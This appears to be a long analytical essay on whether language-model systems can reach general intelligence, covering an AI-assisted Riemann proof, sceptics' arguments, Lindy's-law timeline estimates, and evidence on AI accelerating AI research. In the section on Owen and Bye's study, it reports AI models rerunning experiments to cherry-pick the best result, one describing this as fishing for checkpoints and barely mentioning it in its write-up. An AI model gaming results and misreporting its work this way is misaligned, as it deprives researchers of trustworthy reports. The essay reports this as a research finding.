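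On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge said he discovered the proof "working with Claude", as quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he describes steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

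The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found every step valid. Nobody has yet explained the proof in a way people can follow. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran past 250,000 pages.

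Hardly anyone expected this, even shortly beforehand. In August, Claude had improved a bound on a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis (Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes its announcement). The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That may well have been true of the method, but it gave readers little indication of what would happen in the next three months.

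These results refute the claim that systems built on LLMs can only interpolate between examples they have seen. Nobody had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so no text contained one. Ruthenis argued in 2023 that LLMs must lack something essential because they had made no breakthroughs, and these results mean that argument no longer holds. Moshkovitz's remark about a new construction counts against Byrnes's observation that mathematicians had seen no useful new frameworks from LLMs, though one construction is less than a framework.

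The case against Benson-Tilsen is weaker. He doubts that LLMs form concepts of their own. Nobody has yet understood the 17-million-line Riemann proof, which might contain a deep new idea or a great deal of patient work with old ones. People will know more once they have extracted an argument they can follow. Alpöge also chose the direction of the search, so the proof does not show that Claude could have found it alone.

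The proofs also do not show that LLMs can do work that no program can check, and they do not cover lasting learning from experience or the physical world.

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the Riemann proof as evidence depends on how much more likely it was if the gap is one of degree than if it is one of kind, however surprising the proof was. Suppose a reader had put the chance of such a proof by the end of 2026 at 1% if the gap is one of kind and 5% if it is one of degree. If they started at even odds, they should now put the chance of a difference in kind at 17%, the same as after an ordinary pass with chances of 10% and 50%. The proof should move them further only if they had thought a difference in kind would make it much harder still, and that depends on which barrier the critic has in mind. Someone who thinks LLMs can't reason should change their mind a good deal, but LeCun has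 little reason to, because his objection is that they don't understand the physical world.

### Housework and driving lessons

In July 2026, LeCun gave household robots and learning to drive as examples of what AI still lacks. A child can clear a dinner table without any special training, and a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a comparison LeCun has made for years.

He has a point about robots. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, but they made frequent mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that relies on a remote human operator for chores it has not learnt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the new models' achievements, but a better score on an evaluation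 doesn't show that a robot can clear the table in a stranger's house.

The lack of such robots is only modest evidence for a difference in kind, because useful household robots might still be years away even if the right method existed today. Developers had trillions of words of text to train on but no comparable data on using hands, and motors, grippers and touch sensors are expensive and break. The evidence would be stronger if developers collected a great deal of robot data, the hardware were clearly good enough (people can already do many chores by operating it remotely), and the robots still failed in unfamiliar kitchens.

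One test was whether a machine could drive safely without a person. By September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars use laser sensors and detailed maps and work only in certain areas, so Marcus was right that scaling alone would not be enough, but he was too pessimistic about the result.

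The other test is whether a machine can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, and no driverless car has come close to learning from so little driving. Waymo's cars have driven more than 120 million miles. Most of that was ordinary service, but its engineers also relied on billions of miles of simulated driving.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the teenager has already spent 17 years watching things move. LeCun would agree, since he thinks people acquire their world model during those years. A fairer test would first let a system train on any amount of video and text, except data recorded by a car's sensors and controls. The system would then get 20 hours at the wheel with an instructor and take an ordinary driving test in a town it had never seen. If LeCun's diagnosis is right, a system with a learnt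 world model should pass well before an LLM of similar size.

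## When a language model is extended, is it still the same method?

Suppose a developer connects an LLM to the kind of world model LeCun wants, and the combination passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice. LeCun and an optimist would agree about everything the car did, but LeCun could say that the LLM succeeded only with help from a different method, while the optimist could say that language models have learnt to drive.

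Many disputes about LLMs are like this, because "language models cannot reach general intelligence" can be about any of three method classes.

- Pure predictors are networks trained only to predict text.
- Transformers are all networks of that design, whatever their training.
- LLM-based systems are anything with such a network inside, including the programs around it.

### One agent, taken apart

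Suppose someone asks a programming agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, why a website loads slowly. The agent started as a network trained to predict text. That network might have continued the request with a second complaint from an imaginary user, since forum pages often go on that way. Reinforcement learning then changed its weights to favour helpful answers, so it is no longer a pure predictor. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings before releasing it in 2022, so few people outside the field have ever used a pure predictor.

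The agent writes out possible causes before it answers. This chain of thought doesn't change the weights or the design, and in 2022 researchers got models to do it just by asking. But the theorem about transformers that answer in one pass no longer applies to the agent.

Next, the agent writes a script that times each part of the page, and a Python interpreter runs it. The interpreter is an ordinary program without weights, so the whole system is no longer a transformer, though the part that wrote the script still is. The agent saves its findings in a file for next week and starts two copies of itself to examine the database and the images.

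| Addition | Pure predictor? | Transformer? | LLM-based system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes, run many times | Yes |
| Code execution | No | Only the part that writes the code | Yes |
| Stored memory | No | Only the part that uses the notes | Yes |
| Cooperating copies | No | Each copy, but not the team | Yes |

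A system in the last column stays there whatever is added to it, because it still contains an LLM. A hospital that uses an LLM to answer its phones belongs in that column too, and it can perform heart surgery, though the LLM plays no part in it.

### Chollet's line

For Chollet, an extended model becomes a different method when it starts to work out something new while in use. He describes an ordinary LLM as a store of small programs learnt from text. A prompt retrieves one and applies it, which fails if no stored program fits the task. When o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, ARC Prize called the result a qualitative shift that no amount of extra computation for GPT-4 would have produced. To explain this, it speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging them.

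If so, o3 is a search algorithm with an LLM inside. But Nat McAleese of OpenAI described its predecessor o1 as just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of more such training. ARC Prize's figures fit that description at least as well. On 100 puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six attempts at each puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024 attempts, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. The larger run therefore looks like 1,024 separate chains of thought per puzzle, each about as long as those in the smaller run, with some way of choosing among the answers. Any backtracking could have happened within a single chain.

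The programmer Simon Willison also wondered whether o1 and o3 still counted as LLMs, since they seemed to do much more than predict the next token. According to McAleese, they still produce one token at a time, but their training and the length of their answers changed. If so, ARC Prize's comment that "architecture is everything" looks wrong, but Chollet's complaint about plain scaling still holds. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model that did not reason before answering, reached only about 10% on the puzzles.

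*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, still treats reasoning models as a second paradigm. It also claims that they can automate a field only if the underlying model knows the field well and something can check answers exactly. This claim is more useful than a new name because one success in a field without such checks would count against it.

### Marcus's line

Marcus distinguishes pure LLMs from what he calls "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he classes GPT-2 as a pure LLM, suspects that GPT-4 was not one because OpenAI may have put symbolic filters around it, and is certain that o3 is not one when it runs Python. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he also classes Claude Code as neurosymbolic. Its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line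 component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he extends this to harnesses in general.

Marcus is right that these parts are ordinary symbolic programs, and he had called for such hybrids in 2018 and 2022. Hybrids also had real opponents, including Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2018 compared them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. But the category is very wide. A reader of Marcus's post on Claude Code pointed out that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output by simple text matching. If that counts, almost every LLM product has been a hybrid.

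How much the symbols contribute is also a separate question. Marcus cites a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in which tools raised the model's exam scores considerably. The chart shows that tools help, as a calculator helps a person, but not that the network lacked the essential part of intelligence. *Tycho* (2026) gives a more direct measurement, using a harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games that can build an explicit program of a game's rules. Compared with direct reasoning, building the program reduced the number of actions by only 4 to 6% for two GPT-6.2 models, and by 6 to 14% for two Claude models when the harness triggered it. When the Claude models could choose whether to use the program builder, they called it once in twelve runs. At least in these games, recent models can do most of the task without an explicit program.

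Sutton, quoted by Scientific American, thinks adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He and Marcus may be talking about different things. A list of chess principles written by an expert is the sort of knowledge Sutton wants machines to learn for themselves, whereas a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of chess. Modern agents could therefore contain plenty of symbols, as Marcus says, even if engineers have written little knowledge into them.

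### A line at teamwork

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat teams of agents as the successor to scaling a single model. They argue that one model trained on many tasks has to compromise. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w* and two tasks with errors *w*² and (1 − *w*)². The best compromise, *w* = 0.5, leaves an error of 0.25 on each task, while two specialists with *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 make no errors on their own tasks.

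The argument works only if the tasks compete for the same weights, and a large network can use different weights for different tasks. It also doesn't apply to the copies in the website example, which have identical weights and differ only in their instructions. Such a team may work faster or catch more mistakes, but it gains nothing from specialised training.

### Is CICERO an LLM?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The system scored 50% on a public set of puzzles. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post by JWS, argued in reply that most of the intelligence had come from Greenblatt, who had found a way to present the grids as text, written long prompts with worked reasoning, and built the search.

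JWS compared the system with CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. CICERO uses a language model to write messages and a planning component to choose moves. JWS called it a system that incorporates an LLM rather than an LLM solution. JWS also said that such a system is harder to scale than a transformer, which developers can scale up by adding layers or training for longer.

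Greenblatt answered that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would score almost nothing in the same program, because they can hardly write code. He also imagined a sceptic who denies that humans are intelligent because they could never reach the Moon. When told about the 1969 Moon landing, the sceptic says that humans didn't get there, but humans plus culture, organisations and science did.

Swapping in a weaker model shows that the network is necessary. GPT-4o alone scored only about 5%, though on a different set of puzzles, so Greenblatt's program was necessary too. When removing either part ruins the result, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

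JWS's remark about scaling suggests a better test, which is to keep the surrounding program fixed and enlarge only the network. A larger language model in Greenblatt's system should write more correct programs and so score higher. A larger one in CICERO would write more persuasive messages, but probably wouldn't improve the planner much. By this test, Greenblatt's system has a better claim to be an LLM solution than CICERO does, and JWS was right that there is a line between "LLM only" and "contains an LLM", even if it is blurry.

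Greenblatt then asked sceptics what they were confident a simple program around an LLM could not do. JWS predicted that, in the near future, systems consisting mainly of an LLM would not consistently fool an interrogator who knew their weaknesses, start projects without human direction, speed up science exponentially, or control robots well in unfamiliar places. JWS also expected new problems to remain difficult for them. The prediction about robots has been right so far, but the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the one about new problems. "Near future" and "exponentially" are somewhat open to interpretation, but JWS made the predictions before the results were known.

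### How each side can avoid losing

A sceptic can defend a claim about what LLMs cannot do by narrowing the definition of an LLM after each success. When o3 solves unfamiliar puzzles, the sceptic can say that o3 is not an LLM, and can likewise call Claude Code neurosymbolic when it writes reliable software. The original claim survives, but it no longer applies to the systems that companies are trying to sell.

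Redescribing a system after a result is not always an evasion. Before o3, in the interview that JWS summarised, Chollet had said he wanted to see models adapt during the test. He had also attributed a rival system's 34% to such adaptation, because the system kept training on each puzzle's examples. So he had stated his criterion in advance, at least roughly. But he had not said that a long chain of thought from a network with fixed weights would count as adapting. JWS, who agreed with him, explained the difference by the fact that an LLM's weights are frozen, which is also true of o3's weights in use.

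Marcus's essay met the same suspicion. In a Hacker News discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader called the essay a surrender, arguing that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been giving him wins since 2022. Another replied that the essay's point was that leaders of the field had dismissed the need for hybrids of networks and symbolic tools. Both readers have a case, because Marcus did predict that networks would need symbols but did not say beforehand how little symbolic machinery would be enough to confirm his prediction.

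An optimist about LLMs can avoid being proved wrong by counting each addition as part of the LLM. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that even his friends who believed most in LLMs did not think scale was all that AGI needed. They thought scale was the most important part and the extras would be easy, but they did not list the extras. If reinforcement learning, tools, memory and perhaps one day a world model all become part of "LLMs" as soon as they work, the forecast that LLMs will reach AGI means only that AGI will include an LLM. Marcus's case for hybrids has the same fault, since almost any network that runs inside an ordinary program would prove him right.

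### Naming the class in advance

People can avoid both errors by saying beforehand which systems a claim covers. They need to specify how developers may train the network, what programs may surround it, whether people may write parts for the task, and which resources may grow. For example, if a claim covers only guns without rockets, nobody has to decide whether a gun with a rocket stage, which can put a satellite in orbit, is "really" a gun.

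According to *Tycho*, the benchmark designer ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses since September 2026. One is minimal and the same for every company. The other lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, which can raise its score a great deal. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The claim that language models cannot reach general intelligence then becomes at least three claims, which face different evidence.

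One claim is that *no transformer trained only to predict text will reach general intelligence at any size, even if it can write out its steps.* The low puzzle scores of models that do not reason first support this less than they seem to. GPT-4.5, for instance, had some training on human ratings and answered without writing out its steps, so its score is not quite evidence about the transformers in the claim. A model trained only to predict text would refute the claim if it mastered unfamiliar tasks. Developers have little reason to look for one, because adding reinforcement learning costs less than finding out whether prediction alone is enough.

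One version of the claim is that no transformer will reach general intelligence without help from another kind of program, however people train it. LeCun cannot hold this version, because the networks in Meta's V-JEPA 2, an example of his alternative, are transformers. Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't establish it either, since developers could keep training the network. No known theorem rules out a transformer reaching general intelligence on its own. But no transformer has learnt a profession from as little experience as a person needs, and many of the most impressive results are weak evidence about transformers working alone because they involved other programs, such as the checker for the Riemann proof.

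If AGI is possible, the claim that no system containing an LLM will reach general intelligence is almost certainly false when taken literally, because someone could build an AGI by other means and add an LLM for a minor task such as drafting letters. A version worth arguing about covers only systems in which the LLM's weights are fixed and the only additions are a general-purpose computer, the system's own notes and copies of itself, with no parts written for the task.

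This limited version of the claim is close to what developers are testing now. Near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games count against it, as do the newer models that improve at a board game by keeping notes. In its favour, no model has met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and nobody knows whether learning from notes continues over hundreds of hours. If a system of this kind mastered an unfamiliar profession through practice, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If developers succeeded only by updating the weights every night, the sceptics would have been right about fixed weights, even if the company still called the product a language model.

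## If a new method is needed, how far away is it?

AGI may not be decades away even if the sceptics are right that no system built around an LLM with fixed weights will reach general intelligence. Many people conclude that it must be, but the limits of present methods don't determine how long people will take to find a better one. That time has varied widely in the past. The cannon Jules Verne imagined in 1865 could not have carried a crew to the Moon, and the rocket that did came about a century after his novel. Propellers were nearing their limit in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later.

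### What the surveys asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

So most of that group doubted scaling, but the question was vague. It did not say whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which had only just become common. Some respondents may have been rejecting a larger GPT-4, and others every kind of neural network. The answers also don't show how much respondents thought was missing. Someone who expected the one missing idea to be found within a year would have given the same answer as someone who expected a century of work.

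Surveys about dates address distance more directly. The 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines better than people at every task, which Sarma and colleagues point out is 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. They add that rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record in forecasting contests) said 2047. That assumption makes both dates earlier.

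Most academics in one survey doubted that scaling would be enough, while the typical researcher in another expected human-level machines within about 25 years. The surveys covered different groups of people, so their results should be combined with caution. The two views are compatible if the missing ideas are a few decades away at most.

### The family tree

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can never be AGI and asks how new a replacement would have to be. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024.

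Alexander treats these as branching points in an evolutionary tree. Two chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and a network that recognises faces share a much older one. If AGI will not descend from LLMs, it still has to branch off somewhere, and the later it branches, the less remains to be discovered. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning too. He reads LeCun as placing the branch between deep learning and the transformer, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else.

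LeCun's branch may be even more recent. The networks in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and they differ from an LLM mainly in what they are trained on and what they predict.

### Lindy's law

To estimate the wait for another advance as large as the transformer, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Let *t* be the time since the last such advance and *T* the whole gap between that advance and the next. If the present is a random moment in the gap, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *x* years if *T* ≤ *t* + *x*, which is the same as *t*/*T* ≥ *t*/(*t* + *x*). The chance of that is

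1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*) = *x*/(*t* + *x*).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way when he saw the Berlin Wall in 1969. It was eight years old, so he gave it even odds of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine. By the same reasoning, an advance as large as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

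| Advance as large as | Years since (in 2026) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery as large as deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. People who think LLMs alone will lead to AGI expect it in about the same period. He denies only that needing a new method puts AGI safely in the distant future.

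### How far to trust it

The table shows the main weakness, which is that the estimate depends on which past advance one picks and the formula gives no basis for choosing. Alexander chose his because they are the points where LeCun and Marcus say the field went wrong. But a sceptic who thinks the error goes back to the multi-layer perceptron gets a median of 59 years from the same rule.

The present is also not a random moment, because people are asking about the next method in response to the transformer's success. They would not have asked in 2018. No one knew in 2017 that the transformer would be a landmark, and the next landmark may likewise already be described in a paper that few people have read.

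A larger problem is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. The formula also holds if advances arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, estimated only from the time since the last one. Then the chance of two advances within *x* years is the square of the chance of one. If AGI needs two ideas as large as the transformer, the chance of having both reaches 25% after nine years instead of three, and 50% after about 22. If AGI needs only one such advance, but only one in five is of the right kind, every wait is five times as long as for the next advance of any kind, and the median becomes 45 years.

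For someone who doubts that scaling is enough, these assumptions affect the expected timeline more than the doubt does. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough and an 80% chance that it produces AGI within ten years if so. Suppose also that, if scaling is not enough, AGI follows as soon as the missing ideas are found.

- If one advance the size of the transformer will do, the chance of AGI within ten years is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 10/19, or 58%.
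- If AGI needs two, the chance is 38%.
- If only one advance in five is of the right kind, it is 31%.

Raising the chance that scaling suffices from 20% to 30% would add only about three points to the first figure.

Alexander expects a field's easy discoveries to come first, but says that fields usually attract enough new researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Some evidence supports this. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the doublings had continued. Alexander thinks AI will progress faster than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI itself will help.

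But chip density improves in small steps that thousands of engineers can share, and it is much less clear that adding people makes a rare idea come sooner. Alexander also says the leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs still improve with scale. If so, most of the new researchers are working on LLMs, and we can't infer much from their number about the search for a replacement. LeCun's company is one of the exceptions.

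A discovery also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that to scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A company that believed in a new method in 2030 could give it enough computation almost at once, though a method that learns by handling objects would also need robots and years of experience.

His last argument is that new methods take over when old ones stop improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume at the old rate. That could happen if one of the proposals works. However, his own list has nothing between 1967 and 2010. Symbolic AI had disappointed people long before 2010, but neural networks were not ready to replace it because computers were too small and data too scarce. Companies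 can test far more ideas today than anyone could then, but a few months looks like the best case.

### A method that gives little warning

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that imitation can teach a model to keep learning, expects the replacement to be much less like an LLM. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and that developers have been making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. By his standard, an AGI should be able to do what a person can, such as found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, without human help. OpenAI's standard is lower. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

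Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of that design invented farming, science and rockets. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours, and no engineer has to design training for the brain first.

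Several predictions follow, all of them far from the usual view.

- *Computation.* Training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022, or roughly one gaming graphics card. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 23 days.
- *Further research.* Once the method does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, puts the work at millions of person-years.
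- *Warning.* That last stretch would last two years at most, and perhaps no time at all.
- *Date.* "Probably 5–25 years" from 2025, though Byrnes says that nobody knows.

Byrnes expects so little warning because such a system would not start by copying people. An LLM quickly gains a lot of ability from human text but is then, in his view, limited by what people already know. A brain-like system would begin like AlphaZero, which knew only the rules and had to work out everything else by playing. Nearly all the difficulty lies in getting it to understand anything as well as a person does. After that, more training would take it further.

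Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the method yet. Byrnes argues that a problem can stay open for a long time even if its solution turns out to be simple, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 weakens the example. The general point still holds, since a simpler proof may exist, but the case now also shows how quickly an old problem can be solved.

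### Objections to a sudden arrival

In the longest reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, the commenter accepts that a new method may come but disputes that it would come without warning. The commenter argues that somebody will have an inefficient version before anyone has an efficient one. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, but the large data centres built for LLMs could run it, and it would already be better than people at some tasks. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs and train it on human examples, even if brains don't learn that way, because this would bring results sooner. The commenter therefore expects a much larger machine to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody trains a superintelligence on a gaming card.

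The commenter also denies that a simple core leads to quick progress. Thirty pages would be enough to explain how modern LLMs work, but developing them took many years of research. AlphaZero is weaker support for Byrnes than it looks, since chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more computation, even with AlphaZero's method.

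Other readers questioned whether the missing method is in the cortex. One thought the cortex might do much the same thing as a transformer, and that LLMs lack the older parts of the brain beneath it, so AGI would be an LLM with equivalents of those parts added. Another noted that several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that all these designs might have the same limit because they share an approach.

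One commenter saw no reason to expect a better method within five or ten years if LLMs stall, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. Another person replied that experiments have become cheap. A training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. But they thought this alone did not justify more than about a 25% chance of a better method within ten years.

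The critics have the stronger argument about warning. Useful methods have nearly always appeared first in weak and expensive forms, and a company with spare data centres has good reason to run a weak one. The brain proves that some method learns from far less data than an LLM, but not how long people will need to find it. Byrnes bases his dates on personal judgement, and he is more confident than Lindy's law, which gives only a 37% or 38% chance that the wait falls between 5 and 25 years, whether one counts from the transformer or from deep learning.

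If Byrnes is right about the lack of warning, though, the world would look much the same three years before the discovery as twenty years before it. Brooks, by contrast, thinks the next big idea in AI may well not be enough, but he reaches the similar conclusion that nobody knows how far away human-level intelligence is. Someone who doesn't know the distance can't rule out that it is short, so this uncertainty is not the reason to relax that people often take it to be.

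### Can present AI speed up the search?

Current AI could help find a better method by taking over the laborious parts of research or by coming up with the ideas. The evidence that it can help with the laborious parts is now strong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks assigned by its staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the staff also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task. In a survey of 101 people, the typical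 respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months with the best agents.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based partly on Claude's own ratings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

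Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model ability had kept rising at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more computation and investment. A month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a great deal changed in those few weeks.

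If research into new methods also went 1.9 times as fast, Lindy's median wait for another method comparable to the transformer would fall from nine years to just under five. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals, and few kinds of research have less clear goals than the search for an unknown method.

### Who has the ideas?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly for Epoch AI. They chose a recent technique invented by people, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the analysis of the results.

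Neither model came close. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and with equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best, which makes a useless method look good. Among ten runs that differ only by chance, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

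Two newer models were probably trained on text about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an uncredited partial copy of the technique, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but stopped after some poor results. Neither matched the original. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with a new one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to answer them. The papers' own authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, such tests are meant to fill a gap, because most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks where a program can check success, and agents now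 make progress on many of those.

Three research questions are a very small sample, and the models in both studies were already being replaced when the results came out. But the contrast between engineering and ideas also appears elsewhere. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, people devised one of the deeper advances, a new way of adjusting the weights called Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI is credited with helping on four recent improvements. In another case, an AI system made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task thought its strategy was like that of the best people, "but executed better".

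This division of labour may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November study credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, they said that Codex, the company's programming agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. They also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that their own ideas would stay ahead of the agents' for long.

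An insight about pretraining is still an improvement to LLMs, and SDPO is a small discovery compared with the transformer. A successor to LLMs would also be harder to test than a mathematical proof, which is either valid or not, because a new learning method may look ordinary until someone scales it up. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so an agent that ran only tiny experiments would have seen just a fraction of it.

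Owen and Bye's design could in principle settle whether AI can make a discovery as big as the transformer. A developer would train a model only on text from before 2017, the year the transformer was published, give it the computers of the time, and see whether it came up with anything as good. But there may not be enough text from before 2017 to train a model capable of trying, and every model that is capable enough today was trained on text that describes the transformer.
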